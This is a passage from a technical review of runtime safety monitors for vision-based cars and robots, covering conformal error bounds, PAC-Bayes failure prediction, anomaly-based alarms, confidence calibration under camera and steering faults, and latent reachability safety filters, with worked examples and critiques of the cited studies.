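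More bins help only if the monitor gives the two groups different scores. Here both groups get 0.8, so no choice of bins can separate them. A useful check would be to split the bin by something other than the score, such as whether the car is in a bend, and compare the share of safe cases in each part.

No method can give narrow intervals for single images without further assumptions. Suppose that no image occurs twice. Every image in the bin might have a true chance of 0.8 of leading to safety, or 80% of the images might always lead to safety and the other 20% always to a violation, with no visible pattern. Each recorded image has only one label, so the data look the same in both cases, and any method must produce the same intervals.

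Under the second possibility, an interval is right only if it contains 1 for an image that leads to safety and 0 for one that leads to a violation, but the method can't distinguish these images. Even if every interval contains 1, the safe images provide only 80 of the required 95 percentage points of coverage. The unsafe images must provide the other 15, so at least three quarters of the intervals must also contain 0 and therefore cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing narrower intervals requires an assumption, such as that similar images have similar chances of safety, or a coarser target, such as the average over a bin.

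Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the fixed, binned data set. This makes it weaker than it may appear, because the resamples are random draws from a fixed list, and the theorem would hold even if all 6,000 cases in a bin were neighbouring frames from one lap. Whether the bound holds on a new lap depends on how many different laps the list contains. The test coverage above 96% is encouraging, but the test data came from the same random split, so it doesn't establish that the bound holds on new laps.

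### Bounding a whole run at once

For a vehicle, an error bound that holds for a whole run is more useful than a bound on the average error, because a single large error can cause a collision. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) obtains such a bound for simulated parking by treating each recorded run as one calibration case. It uses a world model to predict the vehicle's position and heading several seconds ahead.

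For calibration run $r$, let $E_{h,d}$ be the prediction error at step $h$ in coordinate $d$, such as sideways position or heading. The scale $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error of that kind in the training data. The run's score is its worst error relative to these scales:

$$R_r = \max_{h,d}\ \frac{E_{h,d}}{\sigma_{h,d}}.$$

With 1,000 calibration runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the 951st smallest score becomes the limit $\hat q$. A new run has a score below $\hat q$ with at least 95% probability. Since the score is a maximum, every error in that run is then below $\hat q\,\sigma_{h,d}$. These bounds form a tube around the predicted path that contains the whole actual path with at least 95% probability. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only whole runs need to be interchangeable.

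Kim and colleagues had no violations in 288 parking trials. If the trials were independent, that result would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. When they left out the margin for prediction errors, success with a tractor and trailer fell from 82.3% to 72.9%, and some runs became unsafe.

The guarantee is narrower than this result. It covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in the map of obstacles, which a separate network estimates from the image. It applies only to a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, but the system replans after every short block of actions. Choosing a plan can also break the assumption that new runs resemble calibration runs, because a planner that compares hundreds of candidates may pick one whose predicted path is too optimistic. A monitor for a fixed controller would not have this last problem, since it doesn't choose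 the actions.

*Pixels to Proofs* divides the allowed failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $T$ steps of the horizon, so each one-step bound may fail with a probability of at most $\delta/T$. The probability that any bound fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most $\delta$ even if the errors are dependent.

Because of this division, longer horizons require more calibration data. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = 20$, each step may fail only once in 400 cases, so a finite bound needs at least 399 calibration cases. With fewer, the required rank lies beyond the largest recorded error and the bound is infinite. The method can also be too cautious, because errors often occur together in the same few runs and adding their probabilities counts those runs several times. Scoring whole runs avoids this, but a recording of 100 steps then provides one calibration case instead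 of 100.

### Capping the share of missed hazards

Many users care most about the missed-violation rate, which conformal prediction can limit directly. *Pixels to Proofs* trains a classifier to give safer latent vectors higher scores, then sets a score threshold using only images that violate a constraint. When $\delta = 0.05$, about 95% of those images score at or below the threshold, and the planner accepts only vectors that score at or above it.

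A monitor for the racing car could use the same idea. Its designer would rank the predicted chances of safety for 199 held-out windows that led to a violation and use the 190th smallest as the threshold. The monitor would answer "safe" only when the predicted chance is above that threshold. If a new window leads to a violation and comes from the same source as the 199, the monitor would answer "safe" with a probability of at most 5%.

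This guarantee doesn't depend on the balance of safe and unsafe cases, because it involves only the unsafe ones. It also doesn't require calibrated scores, because only their order matters. But it puts no limit on false alarms. With a poor classifier, the threshold may be so high that the monitor almost never outputs "safe".

The cap also applies to the average over all hazards, not to each type. In the maze described earlier, a filter with a target of 2% accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Setting a separate threshold for each type of hazard would fix this if engineers can list the types and have enough examples of each.

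### Error bounds for a failure predictor

Another weakness of all the conformal guarantees so far is that they hold only on average over the calibration data sets an engineer might have collected, as *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) points out. The engineer has just one data set, and the threshold calculated from it may be worse than average.

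If no scores are tied, the actual coverage with 99 calibration runs and a target of 95% varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. A particular monitor could easily have a coverage of 91%. With 1,000 runs, as in *JEPA-Shield*, the standard deviation is only about 0.7 points.

Farid and colleagues use a different theory, PAC-Bayes (PAC means "probably approximately correct"), to get a bound that holds with high probability for the data set at hand. Their predictor monitors a fixed controller and gives one answer per run, which is correct if it warns at least once before a failure or never warns during a successful run. Consecutive images in a run are strongly related, but this isn't a problem because each run in a new environment counts as one independent case.

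The theory works with a distribution over network weights instead of one fixed network. A prior distribution $P_0$ comes from separate data, and training on $N$ environments turns it into $P$. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over those environments,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior. If they hardly move, the network has had little opportunity to memorise the training environments, and the bound is tight. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the added term is 0.022 for a divergence of 0 and 0.074 for a divergence of 100. This is why Farid and colleagues use half of their environments to obtain a good prior.

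When failures are rare, a predictor can have a low overall error and still be useless. Farid and colleagues give an example in which an observation and an unseen disturbance are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the system fails if their sum reaches 1. The system fails in 12.5% of cases, but no observation makes failure more likely than success, so the predictor with the lowest overall error never warns of a failure. To prevent this, they also derive bounds that weight the missed-failure rate and the false alarm rate separately. These bounds require enough recorded failures, no matter how many successes are recorded.

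The method was tested on a small drone that avoids obstacles using depth images and on a robot arm that grasps mugs with a color and depth camera. The drone needs half a second to stop, so a useful warning must come 10 images ahead. Some drone tests included obstacles hidden behind other obstacles, and the grasping tests used controllers of three different qualities.

| Test | Controller's failure rate in simulation | Error bound | Error in simulation | Errors on hardware |
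|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Grasping, best controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Grasping, middle controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Grasping, worst controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are informative. For the best grasping controller, the predictor's error bound is 8.7%, while a predictor that never warns would be wrong in 12.4% of runs. In simulation, the measured error is only about three percentage points below the bound in every setting.

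The hardware tests are much weaker evidence. No missed warning led to a drone crash, but only 11 of the 30 runs would have ended in failure. Catching all 11 is consistent with missing up to 24% of failures in the long run. The drone's depth images were also computed from obstacle positions measured by motion capture, so the test didn't include the faults of a real depth camera. The grasping tests used a real camera, and the middle controller's error was 13.3%, slightly above the bound. With 30 trials, this could be due to chance or to a difference between the simulator and the real arm.

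This approach would suit the racing car monitor if it only had to predict whether the car will leave the track at any time during a run. It would require thousands of separate runs, which can be simulated but are hard to collect with a physical car. It also gives one error rate for all runs and doesn't show how risky the present moment is, so it can't replace a safety chance.

### New conditions

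Each of these guarantees requires new cases to come from the same source as the data behind it. The conformal method in the 2025 article by Mao and colleagues computes one interval width for each bin in advance, and at run time the width depends only on the predicted chance. If the network gives a foggy image a score of 0.8, that image gets the same interval as a clear image with the same score. Mao and colleagues suggest that the method also helps when a car gets into unfamiliar situations, because the predictions would show more uncertainty and the intervals would widen, but the algorithm has no step that could do this. To widen the interval in fog, the monitor would need a separate signal that the image is unusual.

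## Monitoring when images or vehicle behaviour change

An autoencoder trained only on images from ordinary driving reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a monitor can treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of fog, darkness or some other change. This approach needs no recordings of failures, which are expensive to collect and never cover every way a car can fail.

### An alarm based on badly rebuilt images

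Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle on this idea. It works as follows:

1. An autoencoder learns to rebuild camera images from normal driving. Its error on an image is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.
2. The designer fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on these images.
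3. The designer picks an acceptable false alarm rate $\epsilon$ and sets the threshold $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$, the error that normal images exceed with probability $\epsilon$ according to the fitted curve $F$.
4. At run time, SelfOracle averages the most recent errors, so that one odd frame has little effect, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds $\theta$.

In one example, the fitted gamma distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%.

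Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator with three steering networks and three tracks. The 72 simulations included normal sunny drives and drives with rain, snow, fog, changing daylight or combinations of these. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

With a variational autoencoder and $\epsilon = 0.05$, SelfOracle caught 405 of 526 failures, a missed-violation rate of 23%. Its false alarm rate was 4.6% in normal conditions and 11.9% in altered ones. Because most windows did not lead to a failure, only 28% of the alarms in altered conditions were correct. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 lowered the false alarm rates to 0.2% and 5.2% but raised the missed-violation rate to 44%.

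SelfOracle performed only slightly worse when it had to predict failures six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because their tracks nearly always contained some rain, darkness or other anomaly. An alarm six seconds before a crash may therefore be a response to these conditions, which would have triggered it even if no crash followed.

SelfOracle also receives no information about how well the controller is driving. Its autoencoder shares only training images with the controller, so it gives an image the same score whether the controller steers correctly or off the road.

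### Disagreement between networks

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle and ThirdEye with two measures of a steering network's uncertainty. ThirdEye is a monitor based on maps of the image regions that most influence the steering. The first uncertainty measure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the steering commands vary. The second, a deep ensemble, measures how much the commands vary across several networks, each trained from different random starting weights.

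The test recordings contained 265 failures. Some came from extreme or moderate changes in weather and light, and others from deliberately defective controllers driving in normal sunshine. The table gives the percentage of failures caught, then the percentage of alarms that were correct, averaged over warning times of one to three seconds.

| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Moderate conditions | Defective controllers |
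|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100 / 42 | 92 / 96 | 95 / 100 |

SelfOracle caught 82% of the defective controllers' failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, probably because the images looked normal until the car was about to leave the road. The ensemble of ten caught 87% three seconds ahead. It also took less than 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle.

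Grewal and colleagues present the uncertainty measures as a way to look inside the controller, but their experiment may not show that the measures do this. The recordings came from earlier work, while the networks in the ensemble were newly trained and drove reliably. The ensemble therefore seems to have scored images from the defective controllers' drives without measuring those controllers' uncertainty. If so, the images contained early signs of trouble, and reconstruction error was a poor way to find them.

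It is also unclear how often the monitors would raise false alarms in bad weather that the controller can handle. The paper's methods section describes counting false alarms on normal sunny drives, but its results section describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions. If the methods section is right, the table does not cover false alarms in harmless rain.

### World-model monitors for robots

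Reconstruction error also does not account for motion. An ordinary-looking image gets a low error even if the movement that led to it was wrong, whereas a world model can check a sequence of images and commands together.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on successful runs of a two-armed robot. A technician controlled the robot remotely as it plugged in cables in a data center, and the main failure was a dropped cable. The model uses recent images, joint readings and commands to predict a probability distribution for the next latent features. The anomaly score is the average spread of this distribution, and the monitor flags a run as a failure if the run's highest smoothed score exceeds a conformal threshold.

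This monitor classified 92.0% of runs correctly, compared with 61.0% for one based on autoencoder error. It caught 95.1% of failures, while the autoencoder-based monitor caught 45.8%. These are averages over 32 random splits of the successful runs, but each test had only seven successful runs and nine failures.

The threshold is calibrated on seven other successful runs, with a target false alarm rate of at most 15%. At that target, the standard conformal rule sets the threshold to the highest of the seven scores. Even under ideal assumptions, the share of future successful runs scoring below that threshold would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

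Conformal prediction requires new cases to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, a condition called exchangeability. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their approach violates this condition. Giving each run a single score deals with the dependence between neighbouring time steps, but sensor drift, worn hardware and changes in how the operator works can still make later runs differ from the calibration runs.

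Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, train their monitor on failures as well as successes. Their world model predicts the latent features that should follow from the robot's next planned actions. A small Transformer then converts the sequence of predictions so far into a failure score. Training requires only a success or failure label for each run, not the time when the failure began.

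Foresight's advantage is clearest on long household tasks, where successful runs average 8,557 steps. Its AUROC on these tasks is 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the best competing method. On tasks of about 250 steps, its AUROC is 0.89, slightly below the best competing method's 0.91.

Foresight can perform barely better than guessing when the controller changes. Its AUROC was 0.94 when it was trained on runs of a controller called π0.5 and then monitored another called ACT, but only 0.56 when it was trained on ACT and monitored π0.5. This is probably because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, for example by picking up the next object and then returning to the one it missed. ACT's training runs may contain no such recoveries, so a detector trained on them may classify a recovery as a failure. Foresight's limit on false alarms also depends on calibration runs that match the conditions of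 use.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

The cable robot's uncertainty rose during three aborted attempts to grasp a cable. These attempts were not failures, but they were rare in the training data. Ward and colleagues also expect false alarms from harmless changes, such as a different background color.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by whether they catch a network's wrong predictions. A monitor can be very good at recognising unfamiliar images and still miss many errors, which gives a false impression of safety.

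*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared ways to predict failures of LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from a car's cameras. A map counted as a failure if its lanes were more than half a metre off on average. A score for how unusual the network's internal features were predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.729. Training a classifier on the same features with failure labels raised this to 0.773. Another classifier, which used only the finished lane map, reached 0.825, and adding the internal features did not measurably improve it.

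The opposite problem, a familiar image of an unsafe situation, is common in the data from the 2026 Donkey Car study by Mao and colleagues. The car was unsafe in 47.5% of frames from normal runs, compared with 36.6% in darkness and 29.3% with a blurred camera. An alarm based only on unfamiliarity would go off throughout the dark and blurred runs and stay silent during the unsafe half of the normal ones. (These shares describe particular recordings, so they do not show that darkness makes driving safer.)

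*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tries to reduce false alarms by requiring two warning signs at once. The first is an unfamiliar observation. To detect these, it trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is less accurate on observations unlike those from successful runs. The second sign is high uncertainty in the robot's actions. The monitor samples many possible action sequences and calculates their entropy, which works better than variance because variance can be high even when each option may be clear and safe, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

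The alarm goes off only when both scores stay high over a short period, so the robot can continue in a new setting if it still has a clear plan. But if the plan is clear and wrong, no alarm goes off, however strange the scene is.

### Two anomaly scores for the Donkey Car

Mao and colleagues use anomaly scores to adjust the predictions of a direct CNN, which takes one image and estimates the car's chance of being safe up to 50 steps ahead. A separate world model, trained only on normal runs, supplies an image score $\rho$ and a dynamics score $\delta$. Both scores use the last 100 time steps and lie between 0 and 1.

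The image score is based on $r$, the average reconstruction error over the last 100 images. If $r$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in normal driving, then

$$\rho = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{r-\mu}{2\sigma}\right)\right).$$

An error at or below the normal average gives $\rho = 0$, and one two standard deviations above it gives $\rho = 1$.

The dynamics score is meant to detect faults in the car's movement that leave each image looking normal, such as a steering motor that responds badly. It combines 12 numbers:

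- **Rollout uncertainty (3 numbers).** The world model forecasts latent vectors repeatedly with dropout switched on. The numbers are the average, the peak and the variability of the disagreement between forecasts.
- **Steering patterns (6 numbers).** These include how long the steering stays fixed, how often it reverses direction and how jerky it is.
- **Links between steering and images (3 numbers).** These measure how strongly changes in steering go with changes in the latent vector, how long the response takes, and how much of the steering signal is rapid jitter.

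Mao and colleagues calculate how far these 12 numbers are from their values in normal driving, using a distance that accounts for how the numbers usually vary together. They then scale the distance in the same way as the image score.

The predictor also runs on each original image and eight copies of it with random changes in contrast, saturation and noise, and the monitor averages the nine predicted probabilities. Unlike MEMO, this method does not change the network's weights. If small changes in appearance alter the prediction a lot, the average tends to move towards 0.5.

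### Pulling a confident prediction towards 0.5

The last step is temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on the anomaly scores. For horizon $k$ and an averaged prediction $\bar p$, the corrected chance $g$ satisfies

$$T = T_k \exp(w_1\rho + w_2\delta), \qquad \ln\frac{g}{1-g} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

Each horizon has its own base temperature $T_k$, fitted on normal data. All horizons share the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which cannot be negative, so a higher anomaly score never increases confidence. With 11 horizons, the calibrator has only 13 adjustable numbers.

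Suppose $T_k = 1.2$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.2$, and the averaged prediction is 0.95. Its log-odds are $\ln 19 = 2.94$. In normal conditions, with both scores at zero, the log-odds become $2.94/1.2 = 2.45$ and the corrected chance is 0.92. If darkness raises the scores to $\rho = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the temperature rises to $1.2\,e^{1.1} = 3.6$, the log-odds fall to 0.82, and the corrected chance is 0.69.

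| Averaged prediction | Corrected, normal conditions | Corrected, darkness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The correction weakens warnings as well as reassurances. For example, it raises a predicted chance of safety of 0.05 to 0.31. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it keeps every prediction on the same side of 0.5, so it doesn't affect a car that slows down only when the predicted chance of safety falls below 0.5.

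The rule matters a great deal when the threshold is stricter. If the car slows down whenever the chance of safety is below 0.8, an averaged prediction in this darkness would have to exceed 0.993 to keep the car from slowing down. The monitor then acts almost like a plain anomaly alarm, with the same risk of stopping a car that is driving safely.

### The track and the four faults

The test track was an indoor loop about 20 metres long, with a tiled floor and sharp turns. An overhead camera followed a coloured marker on the car and measured its distance from the intended path. A frame was labelled unsafe if this distance exceeded a limit. These labels are more independent than those in the 2025 article, where people judged the Donkey Car's safety from images. But they are based on distance from a path, so an unsafe frame does not mean the car hit anything.

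Mao and colleagues recorded 25 normal runs averaging 748 frames each. They assigned whole runs to the training, calibration and test sets, which avoids the leakage that a random split of frames can cause. The test set holds 16% of the data, so the results for normal driving come from only about four runs.

To fit $w_1$ and $w_2$, they also altered recordings artificially, for example by adding fog or frost, pixelating images, doubling the apparent speed or pairing images with commands from another run. The real test faults were different:

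- **Darkness.** Low light, recorded in 7 runs.
- **Blur.** A degraded camera image, recorded in 8 runs.
- **Actuation noise.** Random changes to the steering and throttle commands, recorded in 17 runs. (The study calls this fault "Bias".)
- **Latency.** Processing delays and frozen images, recorded in 5 runs.

The faults were present while the car was driving, so they affected its path as well as the monitor's input. The 37 runs contain 22,253 frames. The visual faults may not be entirely new to the calibrator, since pixelation removes fine detail much as blur does. The test is still harder and more realistic than one that applies the same artificial distortion in training and testing.

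### Better calibration of a weaker predictor

All four faults made the safety predictor much worse at separating safe cases from unsafe ones. Its AUROC, averaged over prediction horizons, fell from 0.944 in normal driving to 0.676 in darkness, 0.774 with blur, 0.763 with actuation noise and 0.756 with latency. In darkness, at a horizon of 50 steps, it was 0.547, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

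The predictor also remained too confident. The next table shows expected calibration error (ECE) under each fault. The strongest baseline, density-aware calibration, raises the temperature when an image's features lie far from those of familiar images. The last row is calculated from the share of safe frames in each set of recordings.

| Method | Darkness | Blur | Actuation noise | Latency | Mean |
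|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Averaging and both anomaly scores | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |
| Always predicting 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.207 | 0.024 | 0.074 | 0.110 |

The method reduces the mean error by 37% compared with density-aware calibration and has the lowest error of the tested methods under every fault. But a monitor that always predicted 0.5 would have a slightly lower mean error than this method, because the recordings contain fairly equal numbers of safe and unsafe frames.

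The full method is still more useful than a constant 0.5 because its predictions retain some information about which cases are safe. A Brier score, unlike ECE, would show whether the monitor reduced its confidence in the right cases or in nearly all of them.

Lowering confidence also can't restore a predictor's lost ability to tell safe situations from unsafe ones. If darkness hides the edge of the track, two frames may get the same prediction even though one car is safe and the other is about to leave the track. A higher temperature changes both predictions in the same way. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor would need a better image, another sensor or a predictor that had learned to use dark images.

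On normal test runs, the method's mean ECE was 0.121, about as high as under the faults. Mao and colleagues describe this as preserving normal performance, but they give no uncalibrated figure for comparison. The image score may contribute to this miscalibration, because it rises above zero whenever the reconstruction error exceeds the normal average. This must happen in many ordinary frames, and each time the score lowers the confidence of a predictor that works well in these conditions.

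### Why the dynamics score added so little

Averaging over altered images without either anomaly score gave a mean ECE of 0.162, lower than the best baseline's. Adding only the dynamics score reduced it to 0.148, and adding only the image score reduced it to 0.116. Using both scores also gave 0.116, which was not significantly different from using the image score alone ($p = 0.66$).

The significance test compares 20 pairs of results from four faults and five random splits of the calibration data. The splits reuse the same test drives, so the test indicates how much the results depend on the choice of calibration data. It can't show that the dynamics score would be equally unhelpful with another car or track.

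The image score alone distinguished actuation noise from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.813 and latency from normal driving with 0.809, nearly as well as it detected the visual faults. The dynamics score alone reached 0.669 and 0.558, although Mao and colleagues had expected it to help with these two faults because neither directly distorts what the camera sees. They explain the image score's performance by the closed loop between camera and car. Faulty steering pushes the car off its usual path, the camera then records unusual views, and the reconstruction error rises.

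The SelfOracle results for defective controllers fit this explanation, because the images gave a much better warning in the last second before a failure. They also suggest that an image score may detect a steering fault too late, since the fault has to move the car before it can change the view. The Donkey Car's image score could be especially slow because it averages 100 frames, or 10 seconds at 10 frames per second. The published scores cover whole runs, so they do not show how soon the image score rises after a fault starts.

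The explanation is harder to accept because the car was already outside the safe limit in 47.5% of normal frames, compared with 52.4% under actuation noise and 57.4% under latency. Off-path views were therefore common in normal driving, and the world model had presumably learned to rebuild them. The faults may have pushed the car farther out or turned it to more unusual angles, or the fault runs may have differed in some other way, such as room lighting. Normal runs recorded in the same sessions as the fault runs would help distinguish these possibilities.

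The explanation also depends on the fault having a visible effect. Mao and colleagues expect the dynamics score to matter more when camera images do not influence the commands, or when a fault never changes the view. A frozen camera is a difficult case even on the Donkey Car, because the autoencoder rebuilds the repeated normal image well and the image score stays low, even if the car is heading off the track.

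For this car and these faults, the image score and averaging are enough for calibration. Leaving out the dynamics score would also save time, because its repeated forecasts take 279 of the 525 milliseconds the full method needs for one prediction from a cold start. The dynamics score could still help an engineer find the cause of a problem. Adding it to the image score raised the AUROC for detecting actuation noise from 0.813 to 0.843, and if $\delta$ rose, the engineer would have reason to check the steering as well as the camera.

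## Testing whether danger can still be avoided

A racing car is one metre from the edge of the track and drifting outwards, and its controller isn't correcting the drift. A good passive monitor (one that only predicts) would give the car a low chance of being safe a few steps later. But a controller that steered back now would still keep it on the track.

A latent safety filter estimates whether any sequence of commands could still keep the system safe, whereas the monitors tested on the racing car and cart pole estimate whether the current controller will keep it safe. If a proposed command would leave no way to avoid danger, the filter replaces it with a backup command.

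### From a failure margin to a safety value

Reachability analysis answers the filter's question exactly for systems with a few known state variables. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply the same idea to latent vectors. Their filter, LatentSafe, has three learned parts:

1. **A world model.** Its transition rule $f(z,u)$ predicts the latent vector that follows $z$ after a command $u$.
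2. **A failure margin $l(z)$.** This classifier is positive for safe situations and negative for failures. Its training loss is $\max(0, \delta - l(z))$ for a safe image and $\max(0, \delta + l(z))$ for a failure, which pushes the margins at least $\delta$ away from zero on the correct side.
3. **A safety value $V(z)$.** The margin covers only the present moment. The value extends it into the future:

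$$V(z) = \min\Big(l(z),\ \max_u V(f(z,u))\Big).$$

The maximum picks the best next command, and the minimum keeps the smallest margin along the way. $V(z)$ is therefore the smallest margin the system will reach if every command from now on is the best one available.

For the drifting car, the margin is the distance to the edge in metres. The car is 1.0 m from the edge and drifts outwards by 0.6 m per step. The command "hold" leaves the drift unchanged, while "back" reduces it by 0.3 m per step before the car moves.

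| Commands | Distance to the edge after each step | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| hold, hold, hold | 0.4, −0.2, −0.8 | −0.8 |
| hold, back, back | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| back, back, back | 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.7 |

The recursion finds the best sequence by working backwards from the last step, where the value is just the margin:

- **One step left.** At 0.7 m with no drift, $V = \min(0.7, \max(0.7, 1.0)) = 0.7$. At 0.1 m with a drift of 0.3, $V = \min(0.1, \max(-0.2, 0.1)) = 0.1$.
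- **Two steps left.** If the first command was "back", the car is at 0.7 m with a drift of 0.3, and $V = \min(0.7, \max(0.4, 0.7)) = 0.7$. If it was "hold", the car is at 0.4 m with a drift of 0.6, and $V = \min(0.4, \max(-0.5, 0.1)) = 0.1$.
- **Three steps left.** $V = \min(1.0, \max(0.1, 0.7)) = 0.7$.

The present controller always holds, so the car will be off the track at step 3 and its safety chance is 0. Its safety value is 0.7 because steering back would keep it on the track.

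$V$ is positive when some sequence of commands avoids failure and negative when none does, so its sign works as a monitor. Unlike the safety labels in the racing studies, $V$ covers every step up to the horizon, because a single negative margin makes the minimum negative.

To use $V$ as a filter, the system predicts the latent vector that the proposed command would produce. If $V(f(z,u))$ is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the filter issues the command with the highest value. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the filter lets the drifting car hold once, then steers back, and the car comes within 0.1 m of the edge. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it steers back immediately, lets the car hold once, then steers back again, and the car stays at least 0.4 m from the edge. Nakamura and colleagues used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 in their robot experiments to allow for errors and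 delays.

The filter needs only a one-step forecast at run time, because $V$ already accounts for the later steps. Long forecasts still matter during training, when a reinforcement learning algorithm estimates $V$ from runs imagined by the world model. In their car simulation, Nakamura and colleagues started each imagined run from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps to limit drift.

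Training also uses a discounted version of the recursion, with a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, because it has a unique solution:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,l(z) + \gamma \min\Big(l(z),\ \max_u V(f(z,u))\Big).$$

Discounting reduces the effect of distant failures on the value $V$. If the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure $n$ steps away, where the value is −0.5, the discounted value is $1 - 1.5\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, this is positive whenever the failure is more than 20 steps away, so the sign of $V$ would not predict the failure at the 60 to 180 steps used in the racing studies.

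### How close the latent filter comes to the exact answer

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second and must avoid a round obstacle. The car can turn left, turn right or go straight. It has only three state variables, so a grid solver can compute exactly which states make a collision unavoidable.

The latent filter received a color image and the car's heading, while a comparison filter received the true state. The middle two rows below are calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect answers.

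| | True state | Image and heading |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Doomed states judged recoverable | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Recoverable states judged doomed | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Recoverable starts kept safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The latent filter was the more cautious of the two, although their F1 scores were nearly equal. Its backup commands were slightly worse and failed to save ten cars that an exact controller would have saved.

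*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with continuous steering, and the results suggest that recognising a recoverable situation is easier than recovering from it. The latent filter and a filter given the true state again had close F1 scores (0.980 and 0.987), but the latent filter kept 90.8% of recoverable starts safe, compared with 96.0% for the other.

These F1 scores are far higher than those of the passive monitors at long horizons, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The simulated car moves at a constant speed and faces one fixed obstacle, and the filter doesn't have to predict what a particular controller will do.

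The world model does need training data for commands that the controller may never issue. When Nakamura and colleagues trained it only on cars that went straight or turned left, the filter labelled states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. Similarly, if "back" is missing from the drifting car's data, only the first row of its table remains, and the car's value falls from 0.7 to −0.8.

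### Toppling blocks and spilled sweets

The difference between $l$ and $V$ is clearest in a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the margin $l$ did so only at step 28, when they had fallen. In 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

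In the hardware test, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 1,000 of random movements and 150 of spills. They then applied the same filter to two controllers and a human operator.

The first controller had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it often lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. The second controller had learned from careful demonstrations and spilled one sweet in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

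The same filter also worked with new bag colors and a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer than Skittles bags. With one of them, it intervened before the spill but too late to stop it. The filter probably failed because the encoder recognised the bags as similar but the world model predicted their motion incorrectly.

### Treating disagreement as a danger

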